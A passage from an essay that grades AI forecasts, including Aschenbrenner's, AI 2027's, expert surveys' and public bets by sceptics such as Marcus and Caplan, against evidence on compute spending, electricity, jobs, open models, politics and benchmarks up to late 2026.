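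XPT participants forecast the cost of the largest single training run, while Aschenbrenner forecast the cost of building clusters. A training run uses a cluster for only part of its life, so the run can cost much less than the cluster. If a company uses a $500 million cluster for three months and the machines last five years, the run accounts for only $25 million of the purchase price. The XPT's answers therefore can't be used to check Aschenbrenner's forecasts.

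### Clusters and electricity

Spending exceeded Aschenbrenner's forecast, but the largest clusters initially fell behind it. He expected the largest cluster to have about 100,000 H100 chips in 2024 and the equivalent of a million in 2026, which implies roughly 300,000 in mid-2025. The largest clusters companies had disclosed by June 2025 had 100,000 to 150,000. At his growth rate of roughly threefold a year, they were eight months to a year behind his forecast.

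Even those numbers may overstate what went into a single model. Mark Zuckerberg had told investors that Meta was training its Llama 4 models on more than 100,000 H100s, but Meta reportedly used only 32,000. The companies owned enough chips to follow the trend, and Meta alone had planned to have about 350,000 H100s by the end of 2024. But it was harder to connect, cool and power so many chips in one place than to buy them.

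Aschenbrenner predicted that the largest cluster of 2026 would draw about one gigawatt. Converge Digest reports that Microsoft added about that much capacity in the first three months of the year, but this was a company-wide total that could be spread over many sites, while the forecast requires a single cluster of that size. Some projects were smaller at that stage. According to Dubach's *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Stargate UAE, a data centre in the United Arab Emirates that its builders want to expand to five gigawatts, was due to open only 200 megawatts in the third quarter.

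Grading a cluster by its chips can also give a different result from grading it by its power. Aschenbrenner allowed one kilowatt for each H100, but a server with eight of them draws up to 10.2 kilowatts, or about 1.3 kilowatts each. A million H100s would therefore need at least 1.3 gigawatts. Newer chips do more computation per watt, so a one-gigawatt cluster built from them could have more computing power than a million H100s.

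His forecast for total electricity use looks roughly right. He expected AI worldwide to draw the equivalent of 5% of US electricity production in 2026, or about 24 gigawatts. The US Department of Energy estimated that all data centres in the country used 176 terawatt-hours in 2023, and Dubach cites an S&P Global figure that data centres' use of grid power grew 22% in 2025. At that rate, their annual use would have grown by 144 terawatt-hours between 2023 and 2026, or 3.4% of US electricity. Attributing all of that growth to AI makes the estimate too high, but it also leaves out AI in other countries, data centres that generate their own power, and the electricity AI already used in 2023.

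Aschenbrenner also argued that natural gas could power the expansion if companies gave up their climate commitments. Meta later ordered ten gas plants for Hyperion, a data centre in Louisiana that it plans to expand to 7.5 gigawatts. That is close to the ten gigawatts he expected the largest cluster to draw in 2028, although plans of this size are often delayed.

LEAP panellists expected much slower growth. In late 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked them to forecast the total capacity of the world's hyperscale data centres (those of at least 100 megawatts). Capacity had been 36 gigawatts in 2024. For the end of 2030, the median expert predicted 92 gigawatts, the median superforecaster 86 and the median member of the public 83. The International Energy Agency's projections ranged from 62 to 108 gigawatts.

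Aschenbrenner expected a single cluster to draw 100 gigawatts by 2030, more than the median expert forecast for all the world's large data centres combined. He expected all AI to draw about 480 gigawatts that year, equal to the entire US electricity supply and five times the median expert forecast.

The experts' forecast of 92 gigawatts already looks low. It requires an average of 9.3 gigawatts of new capacity a year. At the pace of early 2026, Microsoft alone would add four gigawatts a year, and Amazon and Alphabet both plan to spend more than Microsoft. But that doesn't make 480 gigawatts likely, because AI's electricity use would have to grow twentyfold in four years and annual spending would have to rise from hundreds of billions of dollars to about $8 trillion.

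### Claims of a bubble

Some LEAP panellists saw high valuations and rapid construction as signs of a bubble. Others expected AI agents to raise companies' revenue without requiring more staff. The median expert predicted that leading AI companies' value per employee would rise from $14.2 million in the third quarter of 2025 to $20 million by the end of 2030. For 2026, the median expert gave a 25% chance that it would fall to $13 million or less and a 25% chance that it would reach $21 million or more.

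Anthropic's finances show why investors worry. The company has committed $900.9 billion to purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, and expects to incur $451.6 billion of that by the end of 2030, according to EconoTimes. The total equals eleven years of revenue at its October run rate. The part due by 2030 averages more than $100 billion a year, so Anthropic has to keep growing to pay for its computers. In the filing that disclosed these commitments, Anthropic also warns that its growth may slow sharply (Ehsan, 2026, *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion*). Anthropic has reportedly told investors that it made an operating profit in the second quarter, but Mills notes that the figure excludes employees' stock awards and mostly predates the largest computing deals.

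Microsoft's shares fell by nearly 25% early in 2026 as investors worried about its spending. In July, *Microsoft's cloud just hit a new milestone* (Gerut, 2026) attributed a wider fall in share prices to similar worries and inflation.

High spending cannot refute the claim that AI is a bubble, because investors also spend heavily in bubbles. To argue that $1 trillion a year was affordable, Aschenbrenner cited the nearly $1 trillion that telecoms companies invested between 1996 and 2001, and British railway investment in the 1840s, which totalled about 40% of a year's GDP. Both booms ended in crashes that ruined many investors, although the cables and railways remained useful.

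Revenue is better evidence. OpenAI and Anthropic now earn more than $100 billion a year between them, so sceptics who thought few customers would pay for AI were wrong. Other sceptics could still be right that the companies have promised to buy more computing than their customers will ever pay for.

### Inputs as evidence about abilities

Aschenbrenner's investment forecast is good evidence that he understood the industry, but it doesn't directly test his claim that AI could do a researcher's job by 2027.

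In late 2023 the chipmaker AMD forecast a $400 billion market for AI chips in 2027. Aschenbrenner calculated that this implied more than $700 billion of total AI spending, fairly close to his own forecast of $1 trillion, and remarked that AMD surely took AGI much less seriously than he did. Since the two predicted similar spending despite very different expectations about AGI, observing that spending does little to show which of them is right about AGI.

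It is still some evidence, because investment depends partly on what models can do. Companies decide whether to build the next cluster after seeing what the last one earned. If models had stopped improving in 2024, customers would probably have spent less and construction would have slowed. The invented numbers that follow give an idea of the size of the effect. An observer starts with a 30% belief in Aschenbrenner's view of AGI. She thinks investment had a 90% chance of reaching $500 billion if he is right and a 60% chance if he is wrong, since AI could be very profitable without replacing researchers. After seeing the investment, her belief should rise to 39%:

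0.3 × 0.9 / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.6) ≈ 0.39

Revenue should count for more than investment, because customers pay for work that AI already does. The AI 2027 team now uses revenue in its forecasts. In its data, the leading company's revenue has grown about tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. But nobody knows how much revenue a company with an automated coder would earn, and revenue can grow because more people use the same model.

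Accurate forecasts of AI abilities don't seem to go with accurate forecasts of revenue and investment. AI Digest's respondents were nearly right about several benchmarks but expected about half the actual revenue. Aschenbrenner overestimated Microsoft's revenue and underestimated investment, and we can't tell from either error whether his date for AGI is too early.

Training compute, which his method counts, supports his forecast less than spending does. Public estimates from mid-2025, some speculative, put xAI's Grok 3 about 0.3 to 0.4 orders of magnitude above his trend line from GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 about 0.2 below it and Meta's unfinished Llama 4 Behemoth about 0.8 below it. Only xAI was clearly ahead of the trend, and it had less commercial success than Anthropic or OpenAI.

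Companies were spending much of their money on chips to serve customers and to let models reason for longer. If AI advanced on schedule anyway, much of the progress came from better algorithms and from unhobbling, and Aschenbrenner gave no total for unhobbling. The arrival of an automated AI researcher in 2027 would therefore match his date, but it would not show that the advance required about five orders of magnitude of effective compute.

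## Jobs, robots, public concern and politics

Aschenbrenner expected unhobbling to turn chatbots into "drop-in remote workers", which a company could take on much like new employees who work from home. Such an AI would read the company's documents and messages, use the same software as its colleagues and spend weeks on a project. He thought models would first need to take in enough text at once to learn the background to a job, reason for longer and make full use of a computer. In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, he predicted that these agents would "start to widely automate software engineering and other cognitive jobs" by 2027 or 2028.

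### Remote workers and hiring

That deadline has not passed, but AI was far from automating most office work in 2026. According to Census Bureau figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026), a quarter of US businesses used AI, although more than 60% of computing and publishing firms did. In Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026), 53% of US employees said they used AI at work at least a few times a year, and 16% said daily. Gallup's figure is higher partly because it counts people instead of firms and includes those who use AI only a few times a year. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, 37% of companies reported any effect from AI on operating profit, a share that had not risen.

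Models do much better on samples of office work. GPT-5.4 scored about 83% on GDPval, OpenAI's test of tasks from a range of professional occupations. But these tasks come with instructions and files, whereas employees often have to work out what the task is.

Aschenbrenner had allowed for slow adoption. He thought drop-in workers might arrive before companies had finished integrating weaker tools, and the economic effect could then come suddenly. If so, the 2026 figures are weak evidence about 2028. A drawback of his forecast is that almost any level of adoption before drop-in workers arrive would fit it.

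Customer service has changed more than most work. In October 2026, Revelio Labs reported in *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* that employment was 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. The decline began in rich countries and coincided with the spread of AI chatbots. However, the Philippine industry association says its members added about 60,000 workers in 2025, according to The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry. So why is it still growing?* (2026). The global fall of about 2% a year is a real change but well short of wide automation.

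It is also hard to tell which job losses AI has caused. In February 2026, H&M announced it would lay off 181 workers at a customer service centre in Chicago. The announcement did not mention AI, so anyone counting jobs lost to AI would have to guess whether to include them.

LEAP panellists forecast the hiring of beginners, whom many people expect AI to affect first. In late 2025, people with a year's experience or less made up 7% of new hires at the 15 top technology companies, down from 15% in both 2019 and 2023. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert expected the share to stay close to 7%, reaching 7.8% by the end of 2040. The median superforecaster expected 10% by then. Some panellists thought companies would use contractors and AI instead of junior staff, while others put more weight on the state of the economy.

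The steady median may hide disagreement between experts who expect AI to eliminate junior jobs and others who expect hiring to recover. The accuracy of these forecasts can't be measured yet, because the earliest is for the end of 2026. AI 2027 described a turbulent job market for junior software engineers in late 2026. The low share of junior hires fits that description, but the share had already fallen a year earlier, and AI may not have been the main cause.

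LEAP also asked when three companies with no more than five full-time employees would each be worth at least $10 billion. The median expert gave a 50% chance by the end of 2032, the median superforecaster by 2033 and the median member of the public by 2031. All three groups gave a 5% chance by the end of 2027. Such a company would be worth at least $2 billion per employee, about 140 times the average at leading AI companies in late 2025. Sam Altman's better-known prediction of ten-person companies worth $1 billion "pretty soon" requires only $100 million per employee.

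### Laundry, trucks and shops

ESPAI has dates for both physical and desk work. Grace and colleagues give the median year as a number for only a few tasks and show the rest on a chart, so some dates in the table are upper limits.

| Task | Date for a 50% chance | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Build a website that takes payments | 2028 or earlier | Met |
| Handle phone banking as well as a person | 2033 or earlier | Disputed |
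| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a clothing shop employee | 2033 or earlier | Disputed |
| Assemble any LEGO set with general-purpose robot hardware | 2033 or earlier | Not shown |
| Do a truck driver's whole job | About 2035 or earlier | Not met |
| Do a shop salesperson's whole job | About 2035 or earlier | Not met |
| Install the wiring in a new home | About 2040 | Not met |

The website forecast is the easiest to grade. By early 2026, coding agents had written a C compiler, and a site that takes payments is a much more ordinary project. Respondents gave at least even odds by 2028, so their forecast was too late by two or three years at most.

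Phone banking is harder to judge, because AI must match human operators without annoying customers more. The task includes one-off requests, such as ordering a replacement card. Shrinking call centres suggest that AI handles many routine calls. But a bank may choose a cheaper service even if it is worse, so job losses cannot show that AI matches a good operator.

The dispute about laundry is over speed and reliability. Companies have shown robots folding clothes since 2024, but a company can choose its best video, and ESPAI's standard is the pace of a typical shop employee. For trucks, the disagreement is over what the task includes. Aurora began carrying freight between Dallas and Houston without drivers in 2025, which is truck driving in the everyday sense. But ESPAI's question covers the whole occupation, including bad weather, city streets and unfamiliar loading yards, and requires machines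 to do it better and more cheaply than people.

"Not met" here means that nobody has publicly shown the ability. ESPAI's questions are only about feasibility, so a robot that folds laundry fast enough might already be possible even if nobody has built one, and the forecast dates for the disputed tasks might be too late.

The dates for occupations also depend heavily on the wording of the question. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, re-examined the individual answers on shop sales. Among respondents who gave probabilities for fixed years, the median probability was 50% for 2043 and 90% for 2073. Among those who gave years for fixed probabilities, about 85% chose 2043 or earlier as the year when the probability would reach 50%. Respondents given the same wording also disagreed, with the middle half of the probabilities for 2043 ranging from 30%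 to 90%.

Researchers once expected AI to do some of this work sooner. In the 2016 edition of ESPAI, the median dates were 2027 (now a year away) for truck drivers and 2031 for shop salespeople. Grace and colleagues report that both dates were later in the 2022 and 2023 editions, as were the dates for 15 of the 18 tasks that all three editions covered.

ChatGPT, released between the 2022 and 2023 editions, seems to have changed opinions about some jobs much more than others. Among respondents who gave years, the 50% date for automating AI researchers came forward by about 22 years, and the date for shop salespeople by 3.5. The dates for truck driving and laundry moved by less than a year, which could easily be chance. Some expectations about robots also changed, with the date for a two-legged robot to outrun the fastest people over five kilometres coming forward by 3.5 years.

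Aschenbrenner does not appear to have given dates for any of the physical tasks in the table. He expected AI to automate AI research before it automated jobs that need robots. The evidence so far fits that order, but it doesn't test the dates he did give.

### Public concern

Respondents to AI Digest's survey expected public concern about AI to rise faster than it did. They forecast what share of Americans would name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem at the end of 2025. The share had averaged 0.45% from March to December 2024. The median forecast was 2%, 3.2 times the actual share of 0.625%.

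In a poll of 1,000 people, the difference is only between 20 and about six. Epoch AI suspects that many forecasters picked a small round number. The few who forecast more than 5% had a more definite theory, which was clearly wrong. They expected job losses and fears about safety to make AI a leading public issue within a year.

The AI 2027 team calls public concern its biggest forecasting error, but doubts that it chose the right measure. The team thinks people pay far more attention to AI than they did a year earlier, even though this poll, which asks for the country's main problem, has hardly moved. The doubt is reasonable, because someone can worry a great deal about AI and still name prices, immigration or the government. The poll may therefore show no change until concern is extreme.

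Polls that ask about AI directly get very different answers. In AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (October 2026), 64% of US adults, including majorities of both parties, said AI was developing too fast, and only 8% said too slowly. Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (November 2026) compares five surveys and includes a September Quinnipiac poll in which 73% said they were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

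The 2% forecast was still wrong despite these polls, because it was about a specific question with a known answer. But the polls are evidence against the broader conclusion that AI forecasters imagined public concern that did not exist. Most Americans were uneasy about AI by late 2026, though on the latest available measure few considered it the country's main problem. Direct questions may also exaggerate how strongly people feel, since it is easy to tell a pollster that one is somewhat concerned.

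### Open models

Aschenbrenner expected open models, which anyone can download and run, to fall behind as leading companies stopped publishing their best algorithms. He does not seem to have said when this would happen or how large the gap would become, so his error cannot be measured in months.

Taken literally, his claim was wrong. In mid-2026, the Chinese models DeepSeek V4 and Qwen 3.7 Max were roughly three to six months behind the best closed models and much cheaper to use. American companies had also adopted them. The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (November 2026) covers a congressional report that names Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor as users. The two committee chairmen consider this a security risk and want to bar the models from federal contract work.

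A narrower reading is that the very best models would remain closed, and they have. The gap may also be wider than benchmarks suggest. The AI 2027 team found that Chinese models trailed by about four months on the Epoch Capabilities Index. But a four-month lag would have meant that a Chinese equivalent of Claude Mythos Preview existed by the summer of 2026, which the team doubted.

The plain reading is still better for grading Aschenbrenner, because his policy advice depends on it. He wanted the US to keep its algorithms and trained models out of rivals' hands. If a rival can download something similar a few months later, secrecy delays them by only those months. Some Chinese developers may have trained their models on the outputs of American ones, as American companies allege. That would make the Chinese achievement less original, but it would also show that keeping a model's files secret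 does not stop others from copying much of its ability.

### Government projects

Aschenbrenner's main political forecast is that the US government will have "some form of" AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He describes leading companies agreeing to merge, a few hundred researchers moving to a secure site, and Congress providing trillions of dollars for chips and electricity. But the companies could also stay private and work for the government as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do. This makes the forecast easy to meet in a weak sense, since a large enough defence contract might count.

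None of the stronger signs had appeared by December 2026, and private companies were still paying for the largest clusters. The forecast remains open and is hard to grade early, because he expected the government to do little and then act all at once. He compares it to the spring of 2020, when officials played down Covid and then, within weeks, Congress spent more than a tenth of GDP. His other example is the atomic bomb. Einstein wrote to the president in 1939, the physicist Enrico Fermi got $6,000 for his research, and the full project began only in December 1941.

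Official interest has grown. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) notes that the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, had formally recommended a "Manhattan Project" for AGI. In early December 2026 The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research and leave further work to a small team coordinating with the agency, according to Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports*. Such a team would resemble one part of Aschenbrenner's story. But the companies' *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* announced new safeguards and restricted access to their findings, not a pause.

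Dubach points to other decisions that went against Aschenbrenner's expectations, such as commercial deals and looser export controls where he had expected tighter security. *An AI Manhattan Project Is Not Inevitable* argues that the government has no need for a project. It objects that Aschenbrenner treats AGI as one all-powerful machine, which any government would want to control. If AGI is instead an input to thousands of products, as electricity is, the government can protect the military uses without running the whole industry. This objection is strongest if many companies have similar models, as they did in 2026, and would be weaker if automated research gave one company a long lead.

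Aschenbrenner also expected the mood in Washington to become sombre in 2026 or 2027. That forecast is open too, though some politicians are already alarmed. Senator Bernie Sanders called AI a national emergency in early December, according to Newsweek's *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*. In September he and Representative Greg Casar had introduced a bill to outlaw superintelligent AI and pause advanced development, but it has not become law. Two politicians may not represent Washington as a whole, but their response is nearly the opposite of the one Aschenbrenner predicted. He thought fear would lead the government to build superintelligence itself.

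His warning that key secrets would reach the Chinese government by mid-2026 cannot be judged from public evidence. *America's Superintelligence Project* calls the leading American laboratories "almost certainly CCP-penetrated", referring to the Chinese Communist Party. If that is correct, he may have been right or even late. A successful theft could stay secret for years, so the lack of a public scandal is little evidence either way.

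AI 2027's forecast about China can be checked because its date has passed. In the scenario, the Chinese government recognises the importance of AI in mid-2026, merges the country's main AI projects into one national effort and prioritises acquiring computing power. Its authors concluded that summer that this had not yet happened, because they would probably have heard about it, though they add that they are not experts on China. The separate announcements from Huawei and Xiaohongshu after the July olympiad also suggest that Chinese companies were still competing with one another. If "mid-2026" means June, and this has not happened unnoticed since, the forecast is at least five months early.

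The authors were more accurate on the technical part of the same prediction. They had estimated that China's best models were about six months behind the leading American ones, which they consider basically right, and that China had 12% of the world's AI computing power, which they still find reasonable.

### Revenue as a counterexample

AI 2027's forecasts about a Chinese project and public concern support the complaint that compute counters expect society to react too soon. AI Digest's respondents made the same mistake about public concern. Not all of them are compute counters, but many share the AI 2027 team's expectations. Epoch AI quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's related remark that models become impressive as quickly as people with short timelines predict, but useful only at the pace predicted by people with long timelines.

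Revenue is an exception to that pattern, as Epoch AI acknowledges. The same respondents who overestimated public concern underestimated AI companies' revenue at the end of 2025, expecting only about half the actual figure. Revenue depends on people and institutions as much as opinion polls do, so forecasters did not overestimate the speed of every change outside the laboratory.

One possible explanation is that these outcomes require different numbers of people to act. Revenue can grow quickly when a minority of customers spend heavily, and AI has such customers in software companies and among the 16% of employees who use it daily. Technology ranks high in polls about national problems only if many people name it as the top problem. A national AI project requires officials, legislators and rival companies to accept one plan. Dubach similarly finds Aschenbrenner's dated forecasts more convincing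 on computing and energy than on political coalitions, whose decisions are harder to predict.

The evidence for this explanation is thin. The forecasts about the remote worker and the American government project could both still come true on time. Aschenbrenner was wrong about the direction of change in open models, not its speed. Other forecasters also expected some of these changes too soon. AI researchers surveyed in 2016, for example, expected AI to outperform truck drivers by 2027.

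## What the sceptics predicted and wagered

People usually called AI sceptics make at least three different claims. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, and Yann LeCun, for many years Meta's chief AI scientist, have argued that building ever larger language models would stop bringing worthwhile gains. François Chollet, who designed a set of puzzles called ARC, and Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, argue that benchmark scores overstate how well models handle unfamiliar tasks. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect AI to change society slowly however capable it becomes.

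Few sceptics have given dates, so their bets are especially useful. Both sides had to agree on the terms in advance, and the odds give some idea of how confident they were. Someone who risks *a* dollars to win *b* should accept only if she thinks her chance of winning is at least

a / (a + b)

This is a rough guide, since people also bet to make a point.

### Whether scaling stalled

Marcus had warned since 2022 that "pure scaling", making language models larger and training them on more data, would eventually stop working. By February 2025 he considered this confirmed. He argued in *The most underreported and important story in AI right now* (Marcus, 2025) that investors had put about half a trillion dollars into the idea and still had no AGI.

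If Marcus meant only pure scaling, he was largely right, because much of the progress between GPT-4 and GPT-5 came from longer reasoning rather than larger training runs. He also did better than traders on timing. In January 2024, traders on a prediction market put the chance of GPT-5 coming out that year at 76%. Marcus said it would not come out or would disappoint, and OpenAI released it in August 2025.

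If he meant that AI's abilities would level off, he was wrong. The record on FrontierMath rose from 2% in late 2024 to 41% a year later, and in 2026 AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis. The narrower claim does little to undermine Aschenbrenner's forecast, because he expected unhobbling to supply a large part of the gains.

LeCun gave a more testable example on Lex Fridman's podcast in January 2022. He said that a model trained only on text, even a "GPT-5000", would never learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. Within about a year, chatbots could correctly say what happens to the object. His broader view, that language models are a dead end on the way to human-level AI, has no date, so it cannot be graded.

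Marcus was more accurate about AI agents in 2025. Newport's *Why Didn't AI "Join the Workforce" in 2025?* describes ChatGPT Agent spending fourteen minutes trying to choose an item from a drop-down menu. Marcus told Newport that language models would never deliver what companies had promised for agents. He was right about 2025, but "never" was a much stronger claim, and by late 2026 OpenAI's agents could complete nearly half of the company's two-to-four-hour research tasks without help.

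### Yearly lists of predictions

Marcus publishes predictions every year and grades them himself. At the end of 2024 he judged all seven of his main predictions for that year to be "pretty much right on the money", with a possible caveat for o3. His grading was generous. He had predicted seven to ten models at GPT-4's level, but more than ten companies trained one with comparable compute. He had also predicted no massive advance. GPT-5, the yardstick he named, did not appear that year, but models trained to reason did, and they turned out to matter more than a larger GPT-4 would have. He was clearly right that nobody would find a robust solution to hallucinations, the false statements that models make up.

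Marcus admits one serious error in *25 AI Predictions for 2025*, where he says he was "flat out wrong about investors". He had doubted that OpenAI would raise another large round of funding, but it raised one at a valuation of more than $150 billion.

The same essay sorts his predictions for 2025 into high, medium and low confidence. A year later, in *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, Marcus counted 16 of the 17 high-confidence predictions as correct. That is 94%, which is about right if "high confidence" meant 90% or more. However, the list was easy, because nine of the 17 predict that something will "continue", such as hallucinations, copyright lawsuits or modest profits. A forecaster who assumed no change would have scored almost as well. The XPT's participants did no better against a similar rule, but Marcus's score is still weak evidence of skill.

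The most informative predictions on the list contradicted someone else's forecast. In April 2024, Elon Musk guessed that AI would be smarter than any single human by around the end of 2025. Marcus predicted that there would be no AGI in 2025, and he was right. He was less confident in some of his worse predictions. For example, he gave only medium confidence to his prediction that valuations of major AI companies might start to fall in 2025, and they rose.

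His predictions for 2026 are harder to grade. He expects no AGI in 2026 or 2027, which has held so far. He predicted that work on "world models" and on hybrids of neural networks and symbolic methods would increase, and that a backlash would make AI an issue in the midterm elections for the first time. Polls do show widespread unease, but he set no threshold for either prediction. He also wrote that people would come to see 2025 as the year the bubble peaked. This looks wrong, because spending and revenue both rose far above their 2025 levels, but he hedged by adding that valuations might rise before they fell.

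*Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, by Remmelt and Marcus (not Gary Marcus), sets specific thresholds for a crash by the end of 2026: annual revenue below $1.6 billion at OpenAI or below $400 million at Anthropic, and quarterly data-centre revenue below $8.5 billion at Nvidia. Remmelt, who bet on a crash, gave himself about a 25% chance of winning, and his opponent gave him 4%. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, 42 times the threshold for a whole year. With less than a month left, Remmelt has almost certainly lost. His logarithmic score will be −0.29, against −0.04 for his opponent, a modest penalty because he thought a crash unlikely.

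The roboticist Rodney Brooks set himself stricter rules. On 1 January 2018 he published dated predictions about self-driving cars, robotics and AI, and human space travel, and promised to review them every year until 2050. He had published seven reviews by January 2025. Because he wrote the whole list at once, he could not choose easy questions each December.

Brooks often predicts that something will happen "no earlier than" a certain year. Such a forecast is wrong only if the event comes before that year, so a sceptic could build a good record by choosing very early years. Brooks often avoids this problem by adding a "by" date. For example, he expected people to agree on a next big thing in AI beyond deep learning no earlier than 2023 and by 2027. Chatbots fit the dates fairly well, but they run on deep learning, so it is debatable whether they count.

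### Two bets that went badly for the doubters

In April 2022, the researchers Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu published *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, a challenge to people who thought dangerously capable AI might be three to seven years away. They listed seven milestones and offered to bet that no more than one would be met by a deadline. The odds were even for a deadline of 1 January 2026, or 3:1 in their own favour for 1 January 2030. One person took each version, and Barnett and Besiroglu staked $500 on each.

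| Milestone | Position on 1 January 2026 |
|---|---|
| Over 90% on MATH without a calculator | Met in 2024 |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad | Met in July 2025 |
| Over 80% on every one of MMLU's 57 subjects | Unclear |
| Over 80% on the competition problems in APPS, a coding benchmark | Unclear |
| A training run using 10³⁰ FLOP, or hardware that would cost $1 billion | Unclear |
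| A robot that washes and puts away dishes reliably at near-human speed | Not shown |
| Tesla's self-driving software makes under one major mistake per 100,000 miles | Not shown |

Two milestones were enough to decide the bet, so Barnett and Besiroglu lost both versions in July 2025, more than five months before the shorter one's deadline. Barnett had conceded in March 2023 and Besiroglu in December 2023. Their concessions were good forecasts, because neither of the deciding results existed yet.

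Barnett changed his mind after Google's Minerva scored 50% on MATH. He then looked at the problems himself and found that many were simple calculations. Until then, he had relied on other people's descriptions of the test as very hard. The earlier record of 6.9% was also a poor guide to what larger models could do, because it came from a version of GPT-2. He could have avoided much of this mistake by spending an afternoon on the data first.

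The longer version of the bet was weaker evidence of scepticism than it looked, because risking $500 to win $1,500 makes sense if the chance of winning is above 25%. Barnett privately thought he was more likely than not to lose. Several readers complained that the offer did not contradict the view it was meant to challenge. The terms were unattractive to the other side, since even a person certain of winning would have earned only 33% over almost eight years, or less than 4% a year.

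It is also difficult to bet with someone who expects AI to cause a catastrophe, because they would have little use for winnings afterwards. The economist Bryan Caplan and Eliezer Yudkowsky solved this in their bet on the end of the world by having Caplan pay at the start. Yudkowsky has to pay him back with a premium if humanity is still around in 2030.

Caplan also bet against Barnett, who this time took the optimistic side. ChatGPT had earned a D on Caplan's labour economics midterm, and Caplan estimated in *AI Bet!* that at least 95% of new technologies grossly overpromise. He bet $500 at even odds that no AI would get an A on at least five of his six latest midterms by 30 January 2029, and Barnett paid in advance.

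Three months later GPT-4 took the midterm that ChatGPT had nearly failed. It scored 73 out of 100, which was above the 60 needed for an A and would have been the fourth-best mark in the class. Caplan had imagined a C in 2023, a B within three years and a mixture of As and Bs by 2029, so the first A came about six years earlier than he had expected. "Base rates have clearly failed me," he wrote in *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A*.

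Caplan suspected at first that his own blog post, which included the answers, had ended up in GPT-4's training data. He therefore tried an exam from a new course with no past exams. *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A* reports that GPT-4 got the highest score in the class, which is much better evidence than the first result.

Caplan did not concede in March 2023, because he still saw a 10% to 15% chance of winning by luck. This was reasonable. If an AI has a probability *p* of an A on each exam, and the exams are independent, its chance of at least five out of six is

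p⁶ + 6p⁵(1 − p)

At *p* = 0.9 the chance of winning is 89%, so even a very good student would lose the bet about one time in nine. Barnett graded GPT-4's midterm answers himself and also gave it an A, but in *GPT-4 takes Bryan Caplan's midterm and gets an A* he was not sure that GPT-4 could win the bet. The deadline is still two years away, and 2026 models are unlikely to do worse on undergraduate economics than GPT-4.

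One of Caplan's readers pointed out that anyone who applies the base rate to every new technology will be right at least 95% of the time but will miss every technology that changes the world. The base rate was also for a different question, since a product that disappoints its investors can still pass a midterm.

### Marcus against Brundage

In 2022 Wadhwa and Marcus challenged Musk to bet on his expectation of AGI by 2029 (*Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you’re wrong*). Two years later Marcus challenged him again over his forecast for the end of 2025, and an investor offered to raise the stake to $10 million (*$10 million says we won’t see human-superior AGI*). Musk took neither bet, though he would have lost the second.

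On 30 December 2024 Marcus made a bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* lists ten tasks, and Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of them by the end of 2027. If he loses, he gives $20,000 to a charity Marcus chooses, and if he wins, Marcus gives $2,000 to one Brundage chooses.

The tasks are:

- follow a new film and know when to laugh
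- answer questions about a new novel
- write short biographies without inventions
- learn the basics of almost any new video game within hours
- write persuasive legal briefs without made-up cases
- write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description
- write books good enough for a Pulitzer Prize
- write screenplays good enough for an Oscar
- make scientific discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize
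- turn proofs written in ordinary mathematical language into a form that a computer can check

At those odds, Brundage should have thought he had at least a 91% chance of winning. In January 2025, the 54 people who had answered Metaculus' question *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave him a 17% chance. If he loses, a 91% forecast will have a logarithmic score of −2.40, and theirs will have −0.19. But the odds may exaggerate his confidence, because both men promised to donate the same amounts whoever wins, and the result affects only the choice of charity. The two men also say that the odds reflect Brundage's confidence and warn readers not to infer Marcus's own probability from them.

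Brundage wins if AI can do eight of the ten tasks. Three of them require work at the level of a Pulitzer, an Oscar or a Nobel Prize with little or no human help, so he needs at least one of these even if AI does the other seven. The terms help him by letting the judges count a task that is feasible with about $1 million of computing and ten weeks of one person's work, even if nobody has tried it. The judges also have broad discretion, so the bet may depend on whether they think a novel is good enough.

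AI is probably close on some of the easier tasks. The computer-checked proofs of 2026 suggest that it can formalise mathematics, although the agreed test requires it to succeed on 20 out of 20 papers from different fields. Agents have written a C compiler of far more than 10,000 lines, but people had specified it with unusual care, and the bet requires bug-free code. Marcus was confident that no system would do more than four of the tasks by the end of 2025, and he later wrote that none had. The outcome is still open, but Marcus remains the favourite because some of the tasks require prize-level work.

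Marcus's reaction to the proof of the Riemann hypothesis suggests how an argument over the discovery task might go. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* (2026), he calls the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but gives much of the credit to Alpöge, who guided the work for months. He thinks current AI could not have done it alone, and that an AGI would not have needed a mathematician. Ten days later, Anthropic announced that an internal model had found a solution to the invariant subspace problem. This makes human guidance look less essential than Marcus suggested, though it doesn't refute what he said about the Riemann hypothesis.

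Marcus was not the only one surprised. Mowshowitz quotes a post in which Yudkowsky says that, a week before a proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared, forecasters still expected one around 2035.

### ARC and what benchmarks measure

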